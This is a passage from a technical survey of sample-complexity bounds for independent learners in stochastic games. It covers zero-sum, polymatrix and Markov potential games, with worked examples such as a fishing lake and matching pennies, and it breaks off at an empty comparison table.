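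The constants make the bound much larger. For two players with two actions each and H = 5, the constant in the theorem is at least 3,300 whatever the base rate η₀, so the proof's guarantee requires about (3,300/0.1)^(16/3) ≈ 10²⁴ episodes. Actual play may be far faster. Yorulmaz and colleagues ran the method for 1,000 episodes with exact values in four small games, including a routing game and a three-player public-goods game. The averaged gap fell in all four, though such a small set of games provides little evidence about the worst case.

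Under partial feedback, the players must estimate the values over blocks of episodes, which adds a factor of about 1/ε³. Each player also gives every action a probability of at least ζ divided by that player's number of actions, where the exploration floor ζ is ε/(8H²).

This version also needs a reachability condition: whenever all players respect the floor, play must reach every state at its step with probability at least κ. The fishing lake satisfies this with κ = 0.1, because from the second season on, the full and low states each have probability at least 0.1 whatever the boats do. Other games satisfy it only with a very small κ. Suppose a player can reach the final state of a five-step episode only by choosing the right one of two actions four times in a row. At ε = 0.1, the floor guarantees each right choice a probability of just 0.00025, so κ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Since the bound is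 proportional to 1/κ, the number of episodes grows by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. Yorulmaz and colleagues present their algorithm as free of structural restrictions on the game, which is true when players receive exact values but not when they learn from their own samples, because the game must then satisfy the reachability condition.

### Discounting, and how much faster a method could be

Games without a fixed last step would seem to make the exponent infinite, but discounting keeps it finite. Rewards far in the future count for little, so Yorulmaz and colleagues cut the game off after L steps, run the same method on what remains, and let the players act uniformly at random afterwards. Half of the allowed error covers the cut and half covers the learning. The cut-off is

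L = log(2/((1 − γ)ε)) / log(1/γ), rounded up.

For ε = 0.1, this gives 6 steps at γ = 0.5 and 51 steps at γ = 0.9. If we again ignore constants and assume exact values, the players need about 2 × 10⁸ episodes at γ = 0.5 and nearly 10⁶⁷ at γ = 0.9.

For a fixed γ, L grows like log(1/ε), so the number of episodes grows like 1/ε raised to a multiple of log(1/ε). This bound is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it eventually exceeds every fixed power of 1/ε but stays well below an exponential in 1/ε. The version that learns from the players' own records also has a quasi-polynomial bound if the shortened game meets the reachability condition.

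Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that no method of this type can run in polynomial time, assuming the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD ("ETH for PPAD"). Under this assumption, the line puzzle from the beginning of this section takes exponential time, so no method does fundamentally better than following the arrows. Aviad Rubinstein showed that, under the same assumption, finding a Nash equilibrium in two-player matrix games with n actions takes about n^(log n) time, even at some constant accuracy.

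The proof carries this over to discounted games by reusing the construction of Foster and colleagues, in which a repeated matrix game forces any short list of product profiles to contain a near-equilibrium. Yorulmaz and colleagues add a final state in which nothing more happens, so that the game goes on forever. With discounting, however, a deviation late in the repeated game hardly affects the total, and an error of ε in the discounted total can correspond to an error as large as ε/γ^(H−1) in the original, where H is the length of the repeated game. If H were a power of n, this error would be exponentially large and the argument would fail. At constant accuracy, a length proportional to log n is enough, and γ^(−H) is then only a power of n. The proof therefore needs the stronger assumption, under which matrix games are hard even at constant accuracy.

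For every fixed discount factor and every polynomial limit on the length of the list, there is a constant K such that no polynomial-time algorithm can reach accuracy N^(−K) on all games, where N is the size of the game. As in the work of Foster and colleagues, this holds even for an algorithm that knows the game and controls every player.

The upper and lower bounds therefore roughly match, at least with exact values, with the required time more than polynomial and at most quasi-polynomial. Yorulmaz and colleagues say a gap remains between the bounds. They leave open whether independent learners could succeed in polynomial time if deviations could depend only on the current state and step, and whether coordination weaker than shared random bits would be enough.

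## Two-player zero-sum games and where their argument extends

In a two-player zero-sum game, a single value function V describes both players' interests, since the min-player tries to lower V and the max-player tries to raise it. Shapley showed that every discounted stochastic game of this kind has a value v that each player can secure whatever the other does. If each player uses a policy that secures v, the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, so each player can look for its own policy separately. The hardness argument from matrix games does not apply here, because linear programming solves zero-sum matrix games in polynomial time.

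Daskalakis and colleagues gave the first finite-sample guarantee for independent policy gradient methods in two-player zero-sum stochastic games when the players do not know the transition probabilities.

### One fast learner and one slow one

The players learn in episodes that stop with probability at least 1 − γ at every step, which has much the same effect as discounting. Each player keeps a table of action probabilities for every state and mixes in a little uniformly random play so that no action becomes too rare. After an episode, each player computes a REINFORCE estimate of its gradient from its own record of play. The min-player steps against its gradient and the max-player steps along its own, and each then moves to the nearest valid table of probabilities.

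If both players use the same step size, they can cycle. In matching pennies, the max-player wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If the min-player shows heads with probability p and the max-player with probability q, the value is V = (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2. With exact gradients and very small equal steps, the point (p, q) circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. If play starts at p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the players' gains from deviating always add up to at least 0.8. Larger steps make the point spiral outward.

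If the max-player takes steps 100 times larger than the min-player's, it quickly approaches a best response, which pushes the min-player back towards 1/2 whenever it strays. After a while, p stays within about 0.05 of 1/2, and the min-player can lose at most about 0.1 per round even to a perfect opponent. The max-player does much worse because its q keeps swinging between 0 and 1, as its best response flips whenever p crosses 1/2.

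The theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues has the same asymmetry. If xⁱ is the slow min-player's policy in episode i, then after N episodes

(1/N) × Σᵢ E[ max over π₂ of V(xⁱ, π₂) ] − v ≤ ε.

The slow player's policy from a randomly chosen episode is therefore within ε of optimal in expectation. The theorem does not cover the fast player's policies or either player's last policy. To find an approximate equilibrium, the players can run the method a second time with their roles switched. If the slow player's policy from each run is within ε of optimal, the two policies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

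### Why gradients suffice without convexity

Averaging the strategies of a cycling run gives an equilibrium in zero-sum matrix games but not in stochastic games, where value is not linear in the policy. Daskalakis and colleagues rely on gradient domination instead. With the opponent's policy y fixed,

V(x, y) − min over x′ of V(x′, y) ≤ C × [ G/(1 − γ) + exploration bias ],

where C is the mismatch coefficient and G is the largest improvement that the gradient at x predicts for any allowed change of policy. If the gradient predicts no improvement, x is already close to a best response, so the min-player cannot get stuck at a bad local minimum. A large C weakens this conclusion, because a mistake in a rarely visited state barely affects the gradient.

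This inequality holds the opponent fixed, but both players change their policies. The proof therefore tracks Φ(x), the value of x against a best response. If the fast player always played a best response, the slow player would be descending Φ. Daskalakis and colleagues show that the fast player's responses are good enough on average, because the slow player's policy barely changes while the fast player catches up. Φ has kinks where the best response changes, as at p = 1/2 in matching pennies, so the proof uses a smoothed version of Φ to measure progress.

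The number of episodes grows as 1/ε² divided by the slow player's step size, which scales as ε^10.5, giving ε^(−12.5). The fast player's step size scales as ε⁶. If the noise in the gradient estimates had a fixed size, the steps would have to scale as ε⁸ for the slow player and ε⁴ for the fast one. They must be smaller because REINFORCE becomes noisier as the share of random play shrinks, and that share must be about ε for the slow player and ε² for the fast one.

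Ignoring constants, the bound at ε = 0.1 is about 3 × 10¹² episodes, and the fast player's steps are about 30,000 times larger than the slow player's. The bound also grows as C^17.5, where C is the mismatch coefficient, so doubling C multiplies the bound by about 185,000. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimize these exponents and think they can almost certainly be improved.

Daskalakis and colleagues also looked for a method with equal step sizes whose last iterate converges. A natural candidate is the extragradient method, in which each player takes a trial step and then updates from its original position, using the gradient at the trial point. The standard convergence proof requires variational stability, meaning that the players' joint gradient never points away from the equilibrium. They found a game with one state and two actions per player that violates this condition. The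 method still converged when they ran it on that game with exact gradients, but they had no proof that it always would.

### Letting both players learn at the same speed

Later methods treat the two players alike without giving them more feedback. In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), each player estimates the payoff of its actions in every state and gradually shifts its policy towards a smoothed best response, a softmax that gives actions with higher estimates higher probability. The paper reports a sample complexity of about 1/ε², "up to a smoothing bias".

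The bias is proportional to the softmax temperature τ, so reaching an ε-Nash equilibrium requires a τ of order ε. At low temperatures, softmax almost never plays actions that look bad. In a matrix game with two actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the guaranteed minimum probability of an action at τ = 0.1 is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the earlier bound is therefore exponential in 1/ε when measured by the true Nash gap. They fix this by mixing in uniformly random play with probability τ. The players' final policies then have an expected gap of at most ε after about ε^(−8) samples.

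The learning runs in two loops. In the inner loop, players hold their estimates of future values fixed and learn the matrix game that those estimates define in each state. In the outer loop, they update the estimates. Because each player keeps its own estimates, the matrix games are not exactly zero-sum during learning. Chen and colleagues show that this deviation from zero-sum shrinks by a factor of γ in every outer round, apart from errors in the payoff estimates.

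*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses mirror descent with an entropy bonus, which rewards more random play. In matching pennies, the bonus pulls both players towards probability 1/2, so the circle becomes an inward spiral even when their steps are equal. In most games the bonus also moves the equilibrium slightly, so its weight has to fall over time, which weakens the pull and slows learning. In matrix games, the paper reduces the weight as t^(−1/8), and the gap of the current strategies falls at the same rate.

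In games with several states, each player runs this method separately in every state and treats its reward plus the estimated value of the next state as the payoff. The gap then falls as t^(−1/(9+ν)) for any fixed ν > 0, so reaching a gap of ε takes slightly more than ε^(−9) samples. This bound holds with high probability at every time step, so the players do not need to choose a stopping time in advance. Unlike earlier entropy-based methods, Cai and colleagues' method does not require the players to tell each other how random their policies are.

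Their rate depends on a strong reachability assumption. Under every pair of stationary policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other must be at most some number L. The fishing lake satisfies this with L = 10, since even light fishing by both boats depletes a full stock within 10 seasons on average. A game in which some pair of policies never reaches some state violates the assumption, even if no player would want to use those policies. Daskalakis and colleagues do not need this assumption, because their episodes restart from a distribution that must cover the relevant states.

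Without any reachability assumption, Cai and colleagues prove only what they call path convergence, at a rate of t^(−1/10). Path convergence means that the amount either player could gain by changing its action in the current state, averaged over the steps of play, tends to zero, assuming that both play an equilibrium from the next step on. This keeps the players from cycling in the states they visit often, but they may still play badly in states they rarely visit. A player could therefore gain by deviating toward such a state, so path convergence does not imply a small Nash gap.

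Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, published in October, improved the rate to t^(−1/4), or about ε^(−4) samples, with the same feedback and the same assumption on travel times. In the method of Cai and colleagues, one set of value estimates has two jobs. It must average out noise, which favors quick updates, and it defines the matrix games that the players are learning, which favors slow ones. Zhang gives these jobs to separate estimates:

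1. A fast-moving average tracks the payoffs in each state.
2. A second, slower estimate defines the matrix games. It stays fixed until play has visited every state at least once, and then takes a small step of limited size towards the fast average.
3. Each player updates its policy by mirror descent with a logarithmic penalty that rises steeply as any action's probability approaches zero.
4. The weight of the penalty falls over time, but more slowly when the two value estimates are far apart.

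With A and B actions for the two players, the gap is at most of order (A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1 − γ)^(9/4) t^(1/4)), ignoring logarithms. The number of samples needed therefore grows in proportion to L + 1 and as (1 − γ)^(−9), or as (1 − γ)^(−5) if ε measures error per step rather than in the discounted total. The players need not know L. Zhang reports that Côme Fiegel and colleagues proved a matching lower bound of t^(−1/4) for uncoupled learners in matrix games, so no algorithm can improve the exponent under this feedback. Players who also see their opponent's actions can learn faster.

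The table below leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | What approaches equilibrium | Samples for accuracy ε | How the data cover the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | The slow player's policies, on average | ε^(−12.5) episodes | Restarts, with a finite mismatch coefficient |
| Chen and colleagues | Both final policies, in expectation | ε^(−8) | Every pair of deterministic policies keeps visiting all states, without a fixed period |
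| Cai and colleagues | Both current policies | ε^(−(9+ν)) | Expected travel times of at most L |
| Cai and colleagues, path convergence | Play in visited states, on average | ε^(−10) | No assumption |
| Zhang | Both current policies | ε^(−4) | Expected travel times of at most L |

If the players only want a good policy at the end, V-learning is even faster. It takes about ε^(−2) episodes and needs no reachability assumption, but the policies used during learning may not converge.

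### Zero-sum games with more than two players

With three or more players, the zero-sum condition alone does not make a Nash equilibrium easier to find. Any two-player general-sum game becomes zero-sum if one adds a third player who has no choices and receives minus the sum of the other two players' rewards. Finding a Nash equilibrium of the new game is exactly as hard as finding one of the original game.

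The two-player result extends to more players if rewards also come from pairwise interactions. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each of its neighbors in a network, using the same action in all of them, and adds up the rewards. These two-player games may be general-sum as long as all the players' rewards add up to zero. For one-state games of this kind, Yang Cai and colleagues showed that every coarse correlated equilibrium yields a Nash equilibrium when each player independently plays its average strategy from that equilibrium.

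If σ is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium with n players, then the profile π of their separate average strategies is an nε-Nash equilibrium. To prove this, let wₖ be the highest reward player k can get by deviating from σ. Player k's reward is a sum over neighbors, so the reward from deviating depends on how often each neighbor plays each action but not on how the neighbors' actions are correlated. Therefore wₖ is also the highest reward player k can get by deviating from π. Under σ, each wₖ exceeds player k's reward by at most ε, and the rewards sum to zero, so the wₖ sum to at most nε. The rewards under π also sum to zero, so the players' largest possible gains from deviating from π sum to at most nε. None of these gains is negative, so each is at most nε.

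In a game with several states, the same argument requires that correlation between other players' actions doesn't affect the next state either. Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023) ensure this in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* by letting only one player control the transitions in each state, though that player may differ between states. They obtain the same bound of nε.

Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, allow several controllers in a state, provided their effects on the transition probabilities are additive. The transitions work as if one controller were drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the state, and only that player's action affected the next state. In one of their examples, players choose light or dark clothes, some to match their neighbors and others to differ, and a randomly drawn influencer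 shifts the fashion trend. Their bound is (n + 1)ε/(1 − γ). They also prove that, with more than two players, this additive structure is necessary for rewards plus future values to keep their pairwise form for every possible set of future values.

The result can fail if the next state depends on a combination of actions. Kalogiannis and Panageas give an example that amounts to two rounds. In each round, players 1 and 2 can each take a bonus of 0.05. If both take it in the first round, each loses 0.5 in the second and can't take another bonus. A third player has no choices and receives the negative of the other two players' total reward, so the game is zero-sum and the rewards are pairwise.

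Suppose a shared coin decides in each round which player takes the bonus. Each player then expects 0.05 in total and cannot gain by deviating, so this is an exact coarse correlated equilibrium. If the players instead toss separate coins, both take the bonus in the first round a quarter of the time, and each expects to lose about 0.08. Either could get 0.05 by declining the first bonus and taking the second, so the separate strategies are not a Nash equilibrium.

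Under the one-controller condition, Kalogiannis and Panageas obtain a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time with polynomially many samples. The players learn a coarse correlated equilibrium with SPoCMAR, and then each keeps only its own marginal policy. The players need shared random bits during learning, though not to play the resulting policies, so this is not fully independent learning.

The proof does not extend to ordinary no-regret play, because it covers only equilibria in which the players draw new actions in each state, not those in which they draw a past episode and follow its policies to the end. Kalogiannis and Panageas leave open whether independent policy optimization can reach a Nash equilibrium in these games.

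Requiring stationary policies makes the problem hard again in most networks. For this result, Park and colleagues link two players if they affect each other's rewards or if either of them controls transitions. If the network contains a triangle or a chain of four players, finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even at some constant accuracy and a discount factor of 1/2. To prove this, they take the two-player turn-based games from the previous section, whose rewards are automatically pairwise, and add a third player who absorbs the payoffs.

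The only exceptions among connected networks are stars, in which one central player interacts with all the others, such as a group of attackers facing many separate users. For stars, Park and colleagues prove that fictitious play, in which players respond to their opponents' past behavior, converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium, but they give no convergence rate.

### Where general-sum rewards break the argument

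According to Yorulmaz and colleagues, general-sum games are harder because they lack a common value function and a saddle point, the point where one player's minimum meets the other's maximum. Each step of the zero-sum argument depends on either the common value function or the saddle point.

The proof that turns correlated play into a Nash equilibrium requires the players' total reward to stay the same when they play their average strategies independently. In the game of Chicken from the first section, the total was 9.6 per round in the correlated cycle but only 8.64 under the separate average strategies. The bound on the players' possible gains no longer holds, because a player who deviates may recover some of the lost reward.

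Running a method twice with the roles switched also fails. In Chicken, the two runs may reach different equilibria, and if each player takes its policy from a different run, both may choose D and earn nothing. Zhang's method uses the zero-sum condition even more directly. Each player can work out the other's reward by changing the sign of its own, so the two compute identical value estimates without communicating, which they could not do with general-sum rewards.

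Learning at two speeds has a subtler problem in general-sum games. In a zero-sum game, a small change in the fast player's best response has no first-order effect on V, because that response already maximizes V. The slow player's gradient is therefore also the gradient of Φ wherever Φ is smooth, and following it lowers Φ. In a general-sum game, the fast player maximizes a different function, so its adjustments can cancel what the slow player gained from its own step, and the two may keep adjusting to each other without settling.

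Gradient domination still holds in general-sum games because it concerns one player facing fixed opponents. But these games need not have a single function that improves whenever any player follows its own gradient, as Markov potential games do by definition.

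## Markov potential games with sampled policy gradients

In a Markov potential game, a single function Φ of the joint policy tracks every player's incentives. If one player changes its policy while the others keep theirs, its value changes by exactly as much as Φ does:

Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

This must hold for every player, every pair of policies and every starting state. Each player's value is therefore Φ plus a term that depends only on the other players' policies. The players can still receive very different rewards, and one player's move can hurt another.

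Any profile that maximizes Φ is a Nash equilibrium, because a profitable deviation would raise Φ. At least one such profile is deterministic. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves this by taking any maximizer and replacing the players' policies, one at a time, with deterministic best responses, which keep Φ at its maximum.

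The easiest case is a game in which all players receive the same reward, so Φ is their common value. The two boats from the first section would play such a game if they split their total catch equally. Each would then earn 3 in every season of full stock, however they fished, so heavy fishing would only deplete the lake.

### Two surprises about single states

Markov potential games extend to stochastic games the one-state potential games that have been a standard topic in game theory since the 1990s. Leonardos and colleagues show that a stochastic game can have a potential game in every state without being a Markov potential game, and that a Markov potential game can include states that are not potential games.

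A Markov potential game can contain a zero-sum state. In the first state of such a game, one player could win 1 while the other loses 1. In the next state, each receives what the other got in the first, divided by γ to cancel the discounting. Over the two steps, both players earn the sum of the two original rewards, so their interests coincide even though they conflict in the first state. Play then moves to a state with an ordinary potential game and returns to the start with a fixed probability that neither player controls, so the whole game has a potential.

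Conversely, a stochastic game can be a potential game in every state without being a Markov potential game. One example has two states. In the first, player A receives 2 per step and player B receives nothing, and in the second the payoffs are reversed. Rewards do not depend on actions, so each state is trivially a potential game. The state changes when the players choose different actions and stays the same when their actions match. In the first state, A therefore wants to match and B wants to differ, as in matching pennies. No deterministic profile is an equilibrium, so the game cannot have a potential.

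The fishing lake, without pooling, fails in a less obvious way. With a full stock, a boat gains 1 by fishing heavily and loses 1 if the other does, so the number of boats fishing heavily is a potential for that state. With a low stock nobody earns anything. But in a game with a potential, the gains around any closed loop of lone policy changes must add up to zero, because Φ ends where it began. Start with both boats fishing lightly, and measure average reward:

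- Boat 1 switches to heavy fishing and gains −0.500.
- Boat 2 switches to tossing a coin between light and heavy fishing, and gains 0.042.
- Boat 1 goes back to light fishing and gains 0.104.
- Boat 2 goes back to light fishing and gains 0.313.

The total is −0.042, so there is no exact potential. Boat 1's policy affects how long the stock stays full, and therefore how long boat 2's fishing can hurt it. The term that was supposed to depend only on boat 2 now depends on boat 1 as well. (If boat 2 switches to heavy fishing instead of tossing a coin, the gains do cancel. Checking only deterministic policies would have missed the problem.)

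Leonardos and colleagues show that the whole game has a potential if every state is a potential game and the players' actions do not affect the transitions.

### Climbing the potential

Suppose for now that every player can compute the exact gradient of its own value with respect to its own policy. Player i's value differs from Φ only by a term that does not depend on πᵢ, so this gradient is also the gradient of Φ with respect to πᵢ. Together, the players' gradients form the full gradient of Φ.

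A gradient step usually leaves the set of valid policies, so each player projects the result back onto it. Suppose a player chooses between two actions with probabilities (0.6, 0.4), its gradient is (1, 0) and its step size is 0.1. The step gives (0.7, 0.4), which adds up to 1.1. Subtracting 0.05 from each entry gives the nearest pair of probabilities, (0.65, 0.35). Projecting every player's policy separately gives the same result as projecting the whole profile at once. Independent players who each follow their own gradient therefore perform projected gradient ascent on Φ, and none of them needs to know that Φ exists.

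The players move simultaneously, which is harmless only if their steps are small. Imagine two boats that each earn 1 if they dock in different harbors and nothing otherwise, and suppose that both dock in the north with probability 0.9. Each would do better in the south. If both take a large step and go south for certain, they collide every time, and the potential has fallen from 0.18 to 0. Leonardos and colleagues bound how fast the gradient of Φ can change as the profile moves. It changes by at most β times the distance, where

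β = 2nγA / (1−γ)³

for n players with at most A actions each. With step size 1/β, every joint update raises Φ by at least β/2 times the squared distance that the profile moves. Since Φ is bounded, a long run must contain an update that hardly moves the profile at all. At that point the profile is nearly stationary, meaning that no small feasible change raises Φ by much.

Gradient domination, familiar from the zero-sum case, completes the argument, because it makes a nearly stationary profile an approximate equilibrium. In exact terms, if no feasible change of length at most 1 has a predicted gain above ε′, the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium with

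ε = √S × D × ε′ / (1−γ),

where S is the number of states and D the mismatch coefficient. D enters, as before, because mistakes in rarely visited states barely affect the gradient.

Combining the three steps, Leonardos and colleagues find an ε-Nash equilibrium among the first

T = 16nγA S D² Φ_max / ((1−γ)⁵ ε²)

profiles, where Φ_max bounds the potential. Zhang, Ren and Li (2021), in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, obtained the same 1/ε² rate in parallel. Their bound grows with the sum of the players' action counts, while a central controller running the same kind of gradient ascent over joint actions would face their product.

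A central controller would still have one advantage, because gradient domination makes every stationary point a global optimum when there is only one decision-maker. With several, it guarantees only that no player can gain by deviating alone, and different equilibria can have very different values. Zhang, Ren and Li show that strict equilibria, where any player who deviates alone does worse, are local maxima of Φ, while equilibria in which everyone mixes over all actions are saddle points. In the harbor game, docking in different harbors is a maximum and tossing coins is a saddle. If both boats start with a probability of exactly 0.9 of choosing the same harbor and take small, exact gradient steps, both probabilities will fall to 0.5 and stay there, so the boats will collide half the time. Even the slightest difference between their starting probabilities would have led them to different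 harbors.

### Learning equally fast in every state

The bound is large even for tiny games. For the pooled lake with γ = 0.9, rewards scaled to between 0 and 1, and a uniformly drawn starting state, we can set D = 2 and Φ_max = 10. The bound is then about 1.8 billion updates for an error of 0.5 in the discounted total, or 0.05 per season.

Ding and colleagues speed up learning by removing the visit frequency from the update. An ordinary gradient step in a state is proportional to how often play visits that state, so if play spends 1% of its time there, the player learns there at 1% of full speed. In their update, each player changes its action probabilities in every state in proportion to the values of its own actions, averaged over what the other players do, and then projects the result back onto the set of valid probability distributions.

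The resulting step does not follow the gradient of Φ, so the smoothness argument above no longer applies. The proof instead changes the players' policies one at a time and bounds how much each change affects the other players' gains. One way of bounding these effects gives about κ⁴AnC/((1−γ)⁶ε²) updates, where κ is the mismatch coefficient (or the number of states, if smaller) and C is the range of the potential. Another replaces κ⁴ with κ² or better, but the number of updates then grows as 1/ε⁴. Neither bound contains the number of states explicitly, so both can apply to games with infinitely many states as long as the mismatch coefficient is finite.

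When all players share one reward, the two advantages combine and the number of updates falls to about κAn/((1−γ)⁴ε²). For the pooled lake, this is 320,000, ignoring constants.

### Replacing exact gradients with samples

Without exact gradients, each player can use REINFORCE to estimate its gradient from its own record of an episode. The estimate is correct on average but can be extremely noisy.

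Rare actions give the sampled gradient a high variance. If an action has probability 0.01, its entry in the gradient of log π is 100 when the player takes it and 0 otherwise. With a reward of 1, the estimate for that entry has the correct average of 1, but its average square is 0.01 × 100² = 100. At probability 0.0001, the average square would be 10,000. An exploration floor limits this variance. If each player chooses uniformly among its A actions a fraction α of the time, every action's probability is at least α/A.

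*On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) bounds the variance of the gradient estimate by A²H⁴/α, for A actions, episodes of H steps and an exploration floor α. With two actions, five steps and α = 0.01, the bound is 250,000. Averaging B episodes divides the variance by B, but each update then needs B times as many episodes, and all players must hold their policies fixed while those episodes are collected. A higher floor also reduces the variance, but it makes play more random and keeps everyone further from equilibrium. Every sample bound for these games trades off the floor, the batch size and the step size.

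Leonardos and colleagues use one episode per update and make the steps tiny. They set α = ε², so the variance is of order 1/ε². After T updates with step size η, the squared distance from stationarity is then at most of order

1/(ηT) + η/ε².

Both terms must be at most ε². The second requires η to be of order ε⁴, and the first then requires T to be of order 1/ε⁶. At least one profile in the run is an ε-Nash equilibrium in expectation.

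The other factors in this bound look unreliable. It grows as S²D⁴ and has an explicit horizon factor of (1−γ)/γ³, which falls as the horizon gets longer. For the pooled lake at ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 540,000 episodes, far fewer than the 1.8 billion updates that the same paper requires with exact gradients. *Provable Policy Gradient Methods for Average-Reward Markov Potential Games* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also faults the proof for bounding a policy projected from the true gradient, when the players project from an estimated one.

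Zhang, Ren and Li also reach 1/ε⁶ by a different method, which independently supports the exponent. Their players hold their policies fixed for a long batch. Each player estimates the decision process it currently faces by counting transitions and averaging rewards in its own record. It uses this estimate to compute its action values and gradient, then takes one projected gradient step. All players then discard their data, because the process each one faces changes when the others update.

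The batch length is of order nD⁴S³A³/((1−γ)⁸ε⁴), and the number of updates is of order D²S/((1−γ)³ε²) times the total number of actions of all players and the range of Φ. Their product grows as S⁴, D⁶ and (1−γ)^(−11), and at least as n², although the paper's summary formula has only a factor of n. With high probability, the algorithm bounds the average squared gap, so a profile drawn at random from the run is probably good. The guarantee requires that, under any policies, play can reach every state from every other within a fixed number of steps with at least some minimum probability.

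### From six powers to four and a half

Ding and colleagues lower the exponent to 5 with their faster update. To estimate the value of an action, each player draws two random lengths of play. It plays for the first, records the current state and its own action, and then adds up its rewards over the second. The distribution of the second length replaces discounting, so the sum is correct on average. Everyone keeps playing until the last player has finished. After K of these rounds, each player fits a linear function of known features to its data and updates its policy.

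The regression error shrinks as 1/K, and its cube root enters the Nash regret, so K must be of order 1/ε³. Multiplying K by the 1/ε² updates gives a total of order 1/ε⁵. Leaving aside the range of the potential, the bound also grows as n² and κ⁶. It depends on the number of features rather than directly on the number of states.

This result assumes that the action values are linear in the features, whatever policies the players use. A plain table satisfies the assumption if there is one feature per state-action pair, and Ding and colleagues count tables as a special case. Dong, Wang and Yu (2024) dispute this in *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games*. They argue that the regression requires an invertible feature matrix, which a table would not supply. But for a table, the matrix averaged over the data is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are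 the frequencies of the state-action pairs. It is invertible whenever every pair has some chance of occurring, and the exploration floor ensures this if the starting distribution covers all states. The objection therefore seems too strong, although rarely sampled pairs make the regression harder.

Dong and colleagues reach the same exponent without regression or projection. Each player keeps a running average of its REINFORCE estimates, so old episodes continue to reduce the noise. In each state, the player shifts a small share of its probability to the action that looks best under this average. For example, if the current policy is (0.6, 0.4), the first action looks best and the share is 0.1, the new policy is 0.9 × (0.6, 0.4) + 0.1 × (1, 0) = (0.64, 0.36). This update, known in optimization as the Frank–Wolfe method, always produces a valid policy, so it needs no projection.

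The cumulative Nash regret after T episodes is of order T^(4/5), so reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁵ episodes. The mismatch coefficient multiplies the regret, so doubling it means 32 times as many episodes for the same accuracy. Unlike in the earlier methods, the players can choose their step sizes without knowing the coefficient. A player who runs the method also has external regret of order T^(4/5) even if the other players do not follow it.

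Mao and colleagues reduce the exponent to 4.5 by improving the running average of the gradients. An ordinary average includes gradients from old policies, which become misleading as the players change their policies. At each update, their method corrects for this by adding an estimate of how much the gradient has changed between the old profile and the new one, using the same random sample for both. The correction is less noisy than the gradients because the two profiles are close. The players update after every episode, so they need not agree on when a batch begins and ends. The bound is polynomial in the numbers of players, states and actions, the episode length and the mismatch coefficient, but the theorem does not specify the powers.

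Any method needs at least about 1/ε² episodes, because a game with a single active player is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, for which Mao and colleagues give that lower bound. The gap between the exponents 2 and 4.5 is wide. Zhang, Ren and Li suggest that independent learners do worse than a single learner partly because data gathered under old policies is of little use once the other players have changed theirs, and partly because techniques that speed up single-agent gradient methods no longer improve the dependence on ε.

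### One unbroken run with average rewards

The methods above use discounted rewards or finite episodes. Cheng and colleagues instead study the long-run average reward, with players learning from a single run that never restarts. They assume that, under every joint policy, every state can be reached from every other and the Markov chain over states is aperiodic.

An average-reward gradient depends on how much an action raises future rewards above the long-run average. Each player first estimates its average reward from the second half of an initial period of play. It then divides the following steps into short blocks. In each block, it subtracts the estimated average from each reward and credits the sum to the action it took at the start. The effect of one action fades geometrically as play mixes, so the block length only needs to grow with log(1/ε).

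With exact gradients, the players need on the order of 1/ε² updates. With sampled gradients, the floor on action probabilities is of order ε, and the gradient's squared error must be of order ε². Each update then takes about 1/ε³ blocks, for a total of about 1/ε⁵ steps. To avoid the flaw they see in the earlier proof, Cheng and colleagues bound the distance between each estimated update and the one an exact gradient would have produced.

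Their bound spells out every dependence:

n³ D³ C S⁷ A⁵ κ₀⁹ / (ε⁵ p^(3/2)),

where C is the range of the potential, p is the lowest long-run share of time that any policy spends in any state, and κ₀ measures how slowly play forgets its starting point. The pooled lake is about as favorable as a game can be. It mixes quickly (κ₀ = 1.67), no state ever gets less than 1/6 of the time, and D is 3.9. At ε = 0.1 the formula still gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ seasons, before constants and logarithms. The exponent of ε accounts for a factor of only 100,000. The rest comes from the other terms, and S⁷ alone would contribute 10 million in a game with ten states.

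### Taking turns

Much of the difficulty goes away if the players coordinate. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) gives an algorithm called Nash-CA (for coordinate ascent) that finds a Nash equilibrium of a Markov potential game in about A/ε³ episodes, where A is the sum of the players' action counts. As Mao and colleagues note, the players must take turns learning.

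While one player learns and the others keep their policies fixed, the learner faces a fixed decision process. It can use efficient single-agent methods, which need about 1/ε² episodes per turn, and all of its data from that turn stays valid. If each turn raises the potential by about ε, there can be only about 1/ε turns, for a total of about 1/ε³ episodes. However, all players must follow a shared schedule, and most of them go long periods without improving their policies.

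A centralized method for general games needs only on the order of 1/ε² episodes, but that number also grows with the product of the players' action counts. Nash-CA is better unless ε is smaller than the sum of the action counts divided by their product, which is 10⁻⁸ for ten players with ten actions each. Song, Mei and Bai also prove a lower bound of order 1/ε² times the sum of the action counts for learning deterministic equilibria, so the best exponent of 1/ε is unknown even when players take turns updating their policies.

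The table leaves out constants and all other dependences.

| Method | Samples for accuracy ε | At ε = 0.1 | When players update |
|---|---|---|---|
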